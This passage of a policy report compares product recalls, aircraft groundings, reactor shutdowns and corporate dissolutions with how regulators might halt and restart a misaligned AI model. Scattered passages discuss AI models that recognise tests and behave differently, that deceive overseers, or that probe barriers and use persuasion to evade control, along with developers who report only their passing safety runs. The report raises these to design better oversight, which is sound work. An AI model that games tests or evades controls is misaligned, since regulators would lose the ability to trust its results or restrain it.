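A regulator could restart an AI system in the same order, beginning with users who have no substitute. But those users may not be the right ones to expose first, because a hospital that cannot switch to another model may also suffer most if the repair fails. Abbott's specialty customers were vulnerable in the same way, and lot testing protected them. An AI restart would need a comparable check on the model's outputs before they took effect.

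### Products too important to stop

Abbott had stopped all production before the decree began. In several other cases, FDA let the company keep making some products under supervision because it decided that patients needed them.

An early example is the May 2002 decree against Schering-Plough, a New Jersey drug company. FDA had inspected four of its factories in New Jersey and Puerto Rico 13 times since 1998 and found manufacturing violations affecting about 125 medicines. The decree made the company suspend production of 73 products while it carried out repairs under an outside expert, but let it keep making others that patients needed.

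Genzyme's factory in Allston, Massachusetts, was even harder to shut down. It made Cerezyme and Fabrazyme, which treat rare inherited diseases, and many patients had no good alternative. Genzyme itself stopped production in June 2009 after finding a virus in a tank of cells. The virus does not infect people, but it slows the cells' growth and reduces the amount of drug they make. After production resumed, FDA found fragments of steel and rubber in some vials. The May 2010 decree kept the factory open under an independent expert's supervision and required Genzyme to fill vials for the American market elsewhere. If the company missed its deadlines, it would have to pay 18.5 percent of its revenue from the affected products.

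In June 2021, Philips's American subsidiary, Philips Respironics, recalled millions of breathing machines used for sleep apnoea and other conditions. The sound-dampening foam inside them could break down and release particles and gases into the air that patients breathed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2024) stops production at the main factories but exempts servicing of machines already in use, some exports, and devices on a list of medically necessary products. FDA alone decides which products are on the list, and no court can review its decisions.

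Philips must give the government a share of its net revenue from the medically necessary devices it sells under the exemption. The share began at 10 percent in 2024, rose to 12 percent in 2025 and is 25 percent from 2026 until FDA confirms in writing that the company appears to comply. The payments give the company a reason to finish repairs that it might otherwise delay while it can keep selling its most important products. If hospitals or utilities needed continued access to a halted model, an AI law could let the developer serve them but require it to give the government a rising share of what they pay.

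| Company and date of decree | Main fault | What could continue | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schering-Plough, 2002 | Manufacturing violations at four factories | Medically necessary drugs | $500 million |
| Genzyme, 2010 | Contamination and poor manufacturing controls | Production at Allston, under supervision | $175 million |
| Ranbaxy, 2012 | False data and poor manufacturing | Drugs from factories that the decree did not stop | None under the decree, but $500 million in 2013 to settle criminal and civil cases |
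| Abbott, 2022 | Insanitary conditions | Specialty formula after the expert's report, ordinary formula after FDA's permission | None on signing, but $385 million in 2026 to settle civil claims |
| Philips, 2024 | Manufacturing and reporting violations, after a recall over degrading foam | Medically necessary devices, servicing, some exports | 10 to 25 percent of net revenue from medically necessary devices |

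The Philips decree also sets stricter requirements for the repair than Abbott's does. A testing expert must determine whether the replacement foam will last for the machine's service life, and whether it removes the old risks "without introducing new or similar health concerns". These checks were warranted because some repaired machines had been recalled again, as the Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics* noted. A change to an AI model's training can likewise remove one kind of misbehaviour and introduce another, so a restart test should cover more than the original fault.

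### Slow starts, paid experts and repeat offenders

Consent decrees take a long time to obtain. FDA inspected Philips's factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, in 2021, and the Justice Department opened talks on a decree in July 2022, according to Philips. The court entered the decree in April 2024, almost three years after the recall. Ranbaxy's decree took longer. FDA sent the Indian generic drug maker a warning letter about its Paonta Sahib factory in 2006 and blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs in 2008. In 2009, FDA concluded that the factory had submitted false test data. The decree followed in January 2012.

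Defenders of consent decrees usually reply that other measures protect the public until a decree is signed. Philips had recalled its machines and Abbott had closed its factory long before either company signed, and the import ban kept many of Ranbaxy's drugs out of the country. This is a reasonable defence of using a decree to manage a restart, but it doesn't address a company that refuses to stop voluntarily. An AI regulator could not count on an import ban or a recall, so it would need an interim order that takes effect within hours or days and stays in place while the parties negotiate longer-term conditions.

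A second criticism is that the company under investigation selects and pays the independent experts. Abbott's decree prohibits personal and financial ties between the expert and the company, but it exempts "other consulting or testing work for Abbott Nutrition". An expert who already earns money from Abbott, and hopes to earn more, can therefore certify its factory. The same person may then audit the factory and judge whether their own certification was right. Abbott can also dismiss the expert if it tells FDA within five business days and hires another.

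FDA accepts this arrangement partly because it has too few inspectors to spend months in every troubled factory, and because it seems fair that the company should pay. The expert must send reports to FDA and the company at the same time, so the company cannot remove bad findings before FDA sees them. FDA can inspect the site itself and reject the certificate. An expert who misleads the agency risks losing future work, because other companies hire experts whom FDA trusts.

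Those safeguards are better at preventing a doctored report than a lenient one. The company can still choose an expert known to be easy to satisfy, and FDA may not notice what that expert failed to look for. The Philips decree sets a stricter rule for the financial auditor who calculates the revenue share. The auditor must be acceptable to both FDA and Philips and have no current or former ties to the company. For the experts who certify the factories, Philips only has to tell FDA whom it chose. An AI law should apply the stricter rule to the technical examiner, especially because relatively few people can examine a frontier model and many of them have worked for the companies that build them.

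Some companies also violate the rules again after a decree. Philips's 2024 decree followed a 2017 decree against another part of the group. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013, a year after its decree, and FDA found new violations at two more of its factories. In January 2014, FDA said that staff at one of them, in Toansa, had retested failed materials to get acceptable results and had not reported the failures. The decree did not deter this conduct, but it did contain the damage by letting FDA extend its restrictions to both factories without a new lawsuit.

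The problem at Toansa could also arise in AI, because a developer can run a safety test many times with slightly different prompts or settings and report only the run that went well. An order could guard against this by having the examiner choose the tests and receive every result, including those from abandoned runs.

Decrees also differ in which factories they cover. Abbott's applies only to Sturgis, although the September 2026 settlement also covered allegations about its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. Under the wider Philips decree, FDA can add other factories after a bad inspection, and Philips cannot move production to an affiliate unless the affiliate accepts the decree too. An AI order that named only one model would be easy to evade, because the developer could release a slightly retrained version under another name.

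Critics such as Marler argue that supervision without criminal charges does too little to deter executives. The Justice Department investigated Abbott for years but closed the criminal case in 2026. *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million* (Lynch, 2026) reports that prosecutors wanted felony charges and the head of the Criminal Division supported them, but the department's senior leaders refused. A spokeswoman said the department "does not believe in regulation by prosecution". Senator Schiff launched an inquiry into the decision (CBS News, *Schiff launches inquiry into DOJ's closure of probe into Abbott Labs*, 2026).

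The department can point to the settlement, which is 77 times the most Abbott could owe in daily damages in a year under the decree. But Abbott paid it more than four years after the factory closed, and it concerned formula that government programmes had bought. It is hard to tell from these cases whether prosecution would have made the company more careful. Ranbaxy's guilty plea came too late to show much either way, because the problems at its other factories may already have existed.

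### The missing manufacturing standard

All of these decrees depend on FDA's detailed published rules, called current good manufacturing practice, and AI does not yet have an equivalent. An FDA official quoted in the Department of Justice's *District Court Enjoins Illinois Pharmaceutical Manufacturer* called them "the foundation of a safe and effective national drug supply". An expert who certifies a formula factory confirms that its buildings, equipment, procedures and records meet those rules. The company therefore knows what it has to fix, and FDA can check the expert's work against the same text.

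An expert could inspect an AI developer just as thoroughly and still not know what to certify, because no comparable binding technical rules specify how a developer must train a model, how many tests the model must pass, or how often it may deceive its users. The parties could write such rules into a decree, but they would be negotiating them during an emergency, and the company would know much more about the technology than the officials.

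The physical tests do not transfer well to AI either. A laboratory can grow *Cronobacter* from a sample, and testing does not change how the bacteria behave, whereas a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Abbott can also throw away one contaminated lot and sell the next, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights and therefore the same faults.

Even so, much of what the Abbott expert checks concerns the factory rather than the product, and here the comparison is more useful. An examiner could confirm that a developer keeps complete logs, limits which systems a model can reach, has working monitors, and can switch the model off quickly. Regulators could write standards for these controls now, before anyone can reliably certify the model itself. If a developer failed to meet them, the government would have grounds for a halt similar to those it had at Sturgis, where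 it could act on the factory's condition without proving what had made the infants ill.

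## Suspended licences, grounded aircraft and closed reactors

A consent decree requires the company's agreement, but aviation, nuclear and medical regulators can usually act without such agreement, because nobody may fly an airliner, run a reactor or practise medicine without their permission. They can suspend that permission and decide when to restore it. Like FDA with Abbott's factory, they have sometimes restored it before anyone knew exactly what went wrong.

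### The Boeing 787's batteries

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s within ten days. The first caught fire on a Japan Airlines aircraft parked at Boston's Logan Airport, after the passengers had left. The second forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing in Japan on 16 January. The FAA grounded American 787s the same day, and other countries grounded theirs. FAA (2013) required airlines to show that the batteries were safe before flying again, so the agency did not have to prove them dangerous.

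Even before anyone knew why the batteries had failed, the failures were strong evidence that Boeing had misjudged the risk. According to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, and two occurred within the first 100,000. If the prediction had been right, the expected number in that time would have been 0.01, and the chance of two or more would have been about 0.01²/2, or one in 20,000. An airliner has many systems with predictions like this, so the chance of such early failures in at least one of them is higher, but even with a hundred systems it would be only about one in 200. A regulator could reason the same way about an AI model, but only if the developer had stated in advance how often it expected the model to misbehave.

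The grounding order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required airlines to modify the battery system. Nobody had designed a modification yet, so the aircraft stayed grounded while Boeing developed one. Boeing and the FAA reviewed every potential cause they could identify, and the FAA approved Boeing's plan on 12 March.

Flights could resume from 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. In its directive of that date, the FAA acknowledged that investigators had not determined the cause of either failure, and required three layers of protection instead of a fix for a known cause. Changes to the battery and its charger made a cell less likely to fail, and insulation between the cells made a failure less likely to spread. If the whole battery burned, a sealed steel enclosure would hold the fire and a titanium duct would carry the smoke and gases out of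 the aircraft.

This was reasonable because a 787 that loses a battery in flight can still draw power from four generators on its engines, with two more in reserve. The danger came from heat, smoke and flammable liquid, which the enclosure could contain whatever had started the fire. The enclosure did not have to be perfect. Even if the new batteries still failed twice in 100,000 hours, or once every 50,000, uncontained fires would be rarer than one in 10 million hours as long as the enclosure failed less than once in every 200 battery failures.

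The FAA issued the directive without the usual public comment period because the grounding was a heavy economic burden on airlines. The repair cost about $465,000 per aircraft, which is cheap by aviation standards.

Investigators never fully explained the fires. NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which spread to its neighbours. Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* recounts that the fire destroyed much of that cell, and investigators could only suspect that a manufacturing defect had caused the short circuit. The fault recurred in January 2014, when a cell overheated on another Japan Airlines 787, parked at Tokyo's Narita Airport, but it did not spread to the other cells or damage the aircraft.

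### The 737 MAX

Boeing's next grounding followed two crashes of the 737 MAX. The first, in October 2018, killed all 189 people aboard a Lion Air flight off Indonesia. A single faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and in November it ordered airlines to add recovery instructions to the flight manual.

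An internal FAA analysis, which the House transportation committee released a year later, had estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The agency was relying on pilots to prevent them in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Its crew had cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled, as the instructions required, but apparently could not move the tail surface by hand at that speed. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

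China grounded the MAX the next day, before anyone had read the flight recorders. It acted on the similarity between the two crashes, which both involved nearly new aircraft shortly after take-off. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths.

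The countries that grounded the aircraft first had the better argument. Fatal crashes of new airliners are rare, so two similar ones in five months were unlikely to be a coincidence, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. The FAA waited two more days, which turned out to be harmless. Its serious mistake was in November, when it knew about MCAS but relied on crews to carry out a procedure correctly within seconds, amid several alarms.

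The second grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020. By then, engineers understood how MCAS had caused the crashes, and the FAA required Boeing to remove the fault. The new software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to separate some wiring and train pilots in a simulator. Every stored aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers before it returned to service. FAA inspectors took over the final certification of new aircraft, which the agency had delegated to Boeing.

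Other regulators decided for themselves when to let the 737 MAX fly again. The European Union did so in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Similarly, one government's approval might not allow an AI developer to resume service in other countries.

### The missing bolts on the 737-9

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a larger version of the MAX, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of plug, based on this one incident.

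This halt was short because an inspector can see whether a plug is secure. The FAA used results from inspections of 40 aircraft to decide what the full inspection should cover, and approved the procedure on 24 January. Airlines checked the bolts and fittings on each aircraft and corrected any faults before flying it again. The first flights resumed on 26 January, 11 days before the NTSB reported that four bolts had probably been missing when the Alaska aircraft left the factory.

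Inspecting finished aircraft could not show why Boeing's factory had let one leave with bolts missing. To address that problem, the FAA separately capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until Boeing's quality control improved. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October. A similar combination could suit AI, with a regulator letting a repaired model return to its existing users but barring the developer from adding users or releasing more powerful models until it had corrected the process that produced the fault.

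### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania closed because of how its staff behaved, so its closure is a closer parallel to misaligned AI behaviour than a battery fire is. On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. An investigator interviewed staff through the weekend, and according to an internal NRC memo, those interviews established an immediate safety concern. On 31 March, the agency ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the one running reactor within 36 hours and keep both reactors closed.

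By then the NRC had found that operators had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). In June 1985, an NRC inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep, and a year later the agency criticised a complacent attitude at the plant and proposed a fine for operators' errors. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes this history.

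The order required a detailed plan for safe operation before the company could ask to restart. In its first version, in August 1987, the company blamed poor plant leadership, delays in training replacement operators, an outdated culture and slow reactions at head office. The NRC objected in October that the plan did not address the company's failure to find its own problems or show how the proposed actions would correct each cause. In the revised plan, the company traced nine problems named in the order to four root causes and matched each cause to objectives and actions. An AI regulator should ask for the same links between problems, causes and actions, because otherwise a developer can present a long list of safety work that has little to do with the fault.

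The company retrained its operators and created a separate nuclear division, and its chairman and president retired. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. But the NRC let most of those still working keep their licences, partly because they had admitted their conduct and partly because the plant needed their experience.

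The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to allow the restart, but the company still had to complete a technical checklist under NRC supervision before reaching full power, which would take several months. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million and noted that 24 of the 39 operators had worked at the plant when it closed.

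The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought the NRC had acted reasonably but had no written criteria for what the company or the agency should do after a shutdown. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) also notes that the NRC began allowing unannounced inspections because of the case. This was sensible because an operator who knows an inspector is coming can stay awake for the visit, but an AI model that can recognise a test is much harder to surprise.

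Two decades later, security guards at Peach Bottom also fell asleep on duty. The NRC issued a White finding in February 2008, the second-lowest grade on its four-colour scale of safety significance, and did not close the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* distinguishes this from the earlier case, in which sleeping was a deliberate practice that management tolerated. The distinction is fair, but the later episode also suggests that new managers and one-time training do not keep an organisation alert indefinitely.

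### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The NRC was slower to act at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In early 2001, inspections at another plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water contains boric acid, so a leak through a crack can corrode the surrounding steel. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, says that NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December 2001. They then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

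On 6 March 2002, while the reactor was shut down for refuelling, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water.

In 2004, GAO concluded that the decision to allow the delay lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance specifically for deciding whether to shut a plant, so staff had borrowed rules for changing licences and had not always followed them. NRC (2004) disagreed, arguing that its regulations and the plants' own operating limits covered the vast majority of situations. That was probably true of faults the rules anticipated, but the rules were little help at Davis-Besse, where nobody had yet inspected the suspected damage. GAO recommended a defined process with standards for judging the quality of evidence, and now lists the recommendation as implemented.

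The halt began as a routine outage. On 13 March, the NRC issued a Confirmatory Action Letter, which records steps a company has agreed to take. FirstEnergy agreed to keep the damaged parts as evidence, find the root cause, check for similar damage elsewhere, and get permission before restarting.

The technical explanation never became certain. NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) calls FirstEnergy's account of the corrosion "a plausible scenario" and says that uncertainty about its sequence, rate and nature ruled out a definitive conclusion. The agency accepted this because FirstEnergy was replacing the whole lid with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan, and it could judge the replacement without reconstructing every stage of the old lid's corrosion.

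The NRC was stricter about the human causes. In its first analysis, FirstEnergy blamed managers who had put production ahead of safety, but the agency found this too narrow because it neglected engineering and head office. The company had to produce further studies before the agency was satisfied.

FirstEnergy announced in November 2003 that the plant was ready to restart, apart from a few remaining jobs. Equipment then failed, inspectors found more problems, and the NRC postponed the restart meeting. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004. Because the company had misjudged its readiness, the agency also ordered annual assessments by outside organisations for five years and an extra shutdown partway through the fuel cycle to look for leaks.

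Critics thought this was still too soon. Hauter (2004), in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, complained for the consumer group Public Citizen that faulty valves had forced the plant to shut again barely a day after restarting. The second shutdown was embarrassing, but the operators found the fault during a closely watched start-up. In 2010, inspectors found cracks in about two dozen nozzles on the replacement lid. The original problem had returned within six years, but this time regular inspections caught it before serious corrosion developed.

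### The NRC's restart procedure

Davis-Besse reopened under Manual Chapter 0350, the NRC's instructions to its staff for plants closed because of serious safety or management problems. NRC's *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001) was the version in force when the plant closed. The agency revised the chapter with lessons from Davis-Besse and from Fort Calhoun, a reactor in Nebraska. The current version, NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), is the most detailed restart procedure among the cases here.

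The process can begin whether the company closed the plant voluntarily or under an order. The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to use it, with the agreement of a senior official at headquarters. A plant is more likely to enter the process if the company is still discovering how far its problems extend. If the company already understands them and has a suitable plan, ordinary oversight may be enough.

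The regional head then appoints an oversight panel. A senior regional manager usually leads it, with a deputy from headquarters. The members include the inspector stationed at the plant. Decisions normally need the chair or deputy and at least three other members, including one from headquarters. This limits the influence of local officials who may have missed the original problem. All the voting members in the chapter's model charter are NRC employees, unlike the experts whom companies choose and pay under FDA's decrees.

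Next, the panel reviews the plant's previous four quarters of operation and writes a restart checklist. Each entry must include the problem, its risk, the reason for listing it, who is responsible, and the inspection report that closes it. A separate document gives the detailed basis for each entry. The panel must list any problem graded White or worse, even if it was unrelated to the shutdown. It also lists repeated failures to investigate causes properly, and any condition that leaves the NRC without assurance that the company can or will operate safely.

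The company submits its root-cause analysis and improvement plan. The panel decides which repairs the company must finish before restart and which can wait, and records its reasons for any delay. It also reviews a third-party assessment of the plant's safety culture, meaning how seriously staff and managers take safety, and can carry out its own assessment. At Davis-Besse, the checklist grew over almost a year of inspections to 31 items, ranging from the new lid and emergency pumps to the accuracy of the company's records.

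Public meetings continue throughout. The chapter suggests holding them quarterly near the plant, with a final meeting on readiness before the agency gives permission. Davis-Besse's panel met far more often, and NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2003* lists at least five meetings in December alone. The panel also logged critics' questions and answered them in writing, though some answers were thin. When asked whether the plant's safety report would comply with the rules before restart, the panel said yes, but the only support in NRC (2004) is a general statement that staff review such reports.

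A chance to attend a meeting is also much weaker than a right to challenge the decision. NIRS objected that the NRC's commissioners upheld a refusal to hold a formal hearing on the Davis-Besse restart, and that they emailed NIRS's lawyer less than an hour before they met. The NRC would probably reply that a trial-like hearing could delay a safe restart for months. An AI law could reduce this conflict by letting outside experts submit evidence to the panel and requiring specific answers, without letting each objection suspend the process.

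When the company believes it is ready, NRC teams inspect the plant to check that the listed work is complete. The panel also asks the agency's own staff for objections. In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the panel's chairman, Grobe (2004), describes adding these concerns to a list of matters to resolve before restart. This helps guard against managers who want to finish a long case. The panel then sends a written recommendation to the regional head, who normally permits the restart with the agreement of two senior officials. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart themselves.

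Inspectors may watch the start-up around the clock. The panel usually stays for another three to six months and reviews the plant's performance each quarter. Ordinary oversight resumes only when the company has operated safely, shown improvement, and put controls in place for the problems that led to the shutdown. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* shows that meetings on Davis-Besse continued until at least December, nine months after the plant received permission to restart.

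The chapter warns that putting one plant through this process can take inspectors away from other plants across all four NRC regions. The NRC can manage this because such cases are rare and it has a large technical staff and detailed standards. An AI regulator could copy the panel and checklist fairly easily, but without its own examiners it could only collect the developer's assurances.

### Suspended doctors in Ohio

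Medical boards make similar decisions about individual doctors. Ohio's medical board can suspend a doctor without a prior hearing if there is clear and convincing evidence of a violation and the doctor's continued practice presents a danger of "immediate and serious harm" to the public. At least six members must vote for the suspension, and they can vote by telephone.

If the doctor asks for a hearing, the board must schedule it for seven to 15 days after the request, unless both sides agree otherwise. The suspension lapses if the board does not issue its final order within 75 days after the hearing ends. This deadline prevents a temporary suspension from becoming permanent through delay, but it does not limit the length of the hearing itself.

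The restart conditions are especially clear for doctors whose drug or alcohol use has impaired their ability to practise. They must complete treatment, comply with an aftercare agreement, and obtain two written assessments from board-approved assessors stating that they can practise safely. They then sign an agreement with the board and return under monitoring. For at least two years after the agreement ends, they must file sworn yearly reports on their sobriety.

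The board can let the doctor return to work without knowing what caused the addiction. It relies on evidence of changed behaviour and keeps monitoring for a relapse. A developer might ask for a model to be treated the same way, but a doctor treats a limited number of patients, and the board can suspend the doctor again. If a model's dangerous behaviour returned, it could affect millions of users at once, so the model would need much closer early monitoring and a much smaller first group of users.

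### When a barrier replaces an explanation

| Case | Proof at the time of the halt | Length | Root cause found? | What the regulator accepted | Did the fault recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | Two battery failures, cause unknown | 100 days | Only in part, after restart | Better batteries and a fireproof enclosure | Yes, in 2014, without spreading |
| 737 MAX | Two similar crashes, satellite data and wreckage | 20 months | Yes | New software, training and checks on each aircraft | No crash attributed to it by mid-2025 |
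| 737-9 | One panel blew out | 20 days | After restart | Inspection of each aircraft and a cap on production | No similar blowout reported by mid-2025 |
| Peach Bottom | A tip, confirmed by interviews | Two years | Yes, in management and culture | New management, retraining and a supervised return to full power | Guards slept on duty in 2007 |
| Davis-Besse | Visible corrosion | Two years | Management causes yes, technical cause only plausible | New lid, outside assessments and extra inspections | Yes, in 2010, before serious corrosion |
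| Ohio doctor | Clear and convincing evidence of a violation | Until the board's final order or reinstatement | Not required | Treatment, two assessments and monitoring | Varies |

Regulators were most willing to let operations resume without a full explanation of a fault when they understood how it led to harm and could stop it from doing so. The 787's enclosure protected against battery fires whether they began with a bad cell, a faulty charger or condensation. At Davis-Besse, a new reactor lid replaced the damaged metal, and inspections would reveal another leak. Both faults returned, so it was fortunate that the regulators had not relied on the repairs alone.

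The instructions to MAX pilots in 2018 were a weaker barrier because they depended on pilots responding correctly and quickly in conditions that Boeing and the FAA had not tested adequately. Human approval of an AI agent's actions has a similar weakness if the agent makes hundreds of requests a day and the reviewer has a few seconds for each.

Restarting on this basis is a concern because the company that misjudged the fault often designs the barrier too. *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (AINonline, 2014) reports that Boeing had assumed, without giving an engineering justification, that a short circuit would affect only one cell and would not cause a fire. A few months after that assumption failed, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft promised "no possibility of fire" with the new enclosure, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA was right to review the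 design and the tests behind it, since Boeing's earlier confidence had proved mistaken.

A restart also weakens the company's reason to keep looking for the cause. The 787 investigation continued for another year and a half because the NTSB, which is independent of Boeing and the FAA, was responsible for it. An AI law could similarly assign the unfinished investigation to a body independent of both the developer and the agency that approved the restart.

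Regulators who wait for a proven cause may find that the evidence no longer exists. Fire had destroyed much of the failed battery cell, and nobody could observe how the Davis-Besse cavity had grown. If regulators had insisted on certainty, the aircraft could have stayed grounded and the reactor closed indefinitely, even though a tested barrier or a new part made them reasonably safe.

The argument for barriers is weaker for a misaligned AI model. The calculation for the 787 assumes that a battery fire does not seek out weak points in its enclosure. A model that is trying to evade control may do so, and a barrier that works against ordinary errors could then fail when it is most needed. Before restart, an examiner should have people and other AI systems try to defeat the barrier. The examiner should also prefer restrictions that a model cannot get around through persuasion, such as withholding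 network access to, and passwords for, the systems it could damage.

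## Corporate dissolution and the forced deletion of models

A court can dissolve a corporation, and an agency or court can order a company to destroy a trained model, a sanction called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Both are harsher than the grounding of the 787 or the closure of Davis-Besse, after which regulators expected the aircraft and the reactor to return to service. Governments intend dissolution and deletion to be final, so neither has restart criteria. In practice, the business or the technology often survives in another form.

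### How a state ends a corporation

A corporation exists because a state granted it a charter, and the state can ask a court to take the charter back. The traditional procedure is quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority", in which the government makes a company justify the powers it is using. State corporation statutes now also let the attorney general sue for dissolution.

The grounds for dissolving a corporation are broad. The Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2026), which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as Delaware corporations, covers "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Under section 1801 of the California Corporations Code, the attorney general can sue to dissolve a California corporation that has "seriously offended" against the statutes regulating corporations, or has fraudulently abused its powers. New York's attorney general has similar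 powers over businesses and non-profits. These grounds concern how a company behaves as a corporation, so a developer would not obviously meet them because its model deceived its overseers, but might if it hid that deception from regulators.

Courts add a test of public harm. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), a refinery had joined a combination of sugar companies, handed control to the combination's board, and stopped refining sugar. Judge Finch, writing for New York's highest court, called dissolution "corporate death" and required "grave cause". The state had to show that the company had exceeded its powers and that this harmed or threatened the public. The court found both and upheld the dissolution. The combination then reorganised as a New Jersey corporation and soon controlled nearly all American sugar refining.

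*Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513* lets a court direct a corporation to remedy the problem instead of forfeiting its charter. If a Delaware court revokes a charter, it can appoint receivers and make whatever orders are "just and equitable" for the company's assets, owners and creditors. The Delaware Code keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for at least three years so that it can face lawsuits, pay its debts and sell its property.

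A dissolved AI developer's property would include its model's weights, which might be worth more than everything else it owned. A receiver trying to repay creditors would normally want to sell them. Unless the court dealt with the weights separately, dissolution could pass a dangerous model to a buyer who knew less about its faults than the developer did.

### Charities, a drug company and an accounting firm

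New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation in June 2018, alleging that the charity had spent money to benefit Donald Trump's businesses and his 2016 campaign. That December, the foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision. In November 2019, a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million in damages. That money and the foundation's remaining funds, about $1.8 million, went to charities. Dissolution was easy because the foundation had no employees and did not contest it.

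The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group with millions of members, did contest its dissolution. In August 2020, New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the NRA, alleging that its executives had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit (Crowell & Moring, *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid*, 2022). Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022, before any trial.

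Cohen ruled against dissolution mainly because the alleged misconduct had hurt the NRA and its members, whereas dissolution requires harm to the public. Courthouse News reported that the complaint did not allege that the NRA existed mainly for misconduct or could no longer do legitimate work. Cohen also noted that fines and restitution could address the spending. The NonProfit Times' *Judge Rules N.Y. Can't Dissolve NRA* reports that he said dissolution might restrict the members' freedom of speech and assembly and should be "the last option, not the first". The rest of the lawsuit continued, and in 2024 a jury found that the NRA's former head, Wayne LaPierre, owed the organization $4.35 million.

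A court could reason similarly about an AI developer with one dangerous model and several useful ones. The public harm would be easier to prove than in the NRA case, but the developer could argue that restricting the dangerous model would be enough.

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, ended through bankruptcy instead of an attorney general's dissolution suit. It filed in 2019 and has twice pleaded guilty to federal charges over its marketing. A judge confirmed its bankruptcy plan on 18 November 2025, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026). Knauth (2026) reported that Purdue's criminal sentencing on 28 April 2026 removed the last obstacle to the plan, and that the company said on 1 May it had ceased operations.

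Purdue's business assets went to a new public benefit company, Knoa Pharma, which is to supply addiction treatments and drugs that reverse overdoses. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, will contribute about $6.5 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. A similar transfer could keep an AI developer's staff and computers together under new management. Purdue's transfer took nearly seven years, though, so a government would need to halt the dangerous model separately in the meantime.

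A prosecution can also put a company out of business without a dissolution order. In March 2002, federal prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, for obstructing justice by getting staff to destroy documents about its client Enron. Many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August because federal rules bar convicted felons from that work. In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then, the firm had around 200 employees left, down from about 28,000 in the United States.

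An AI halt could have the same effect if it lasted long enough for customers to move permanently to a competitor. Regulators should therefore not assume that an order is reversible just because it is temporary.

### Orders to delete a model

Forced deletion of a model is the closest AI counterpart to dissolving a company, but the company survives. The main American precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

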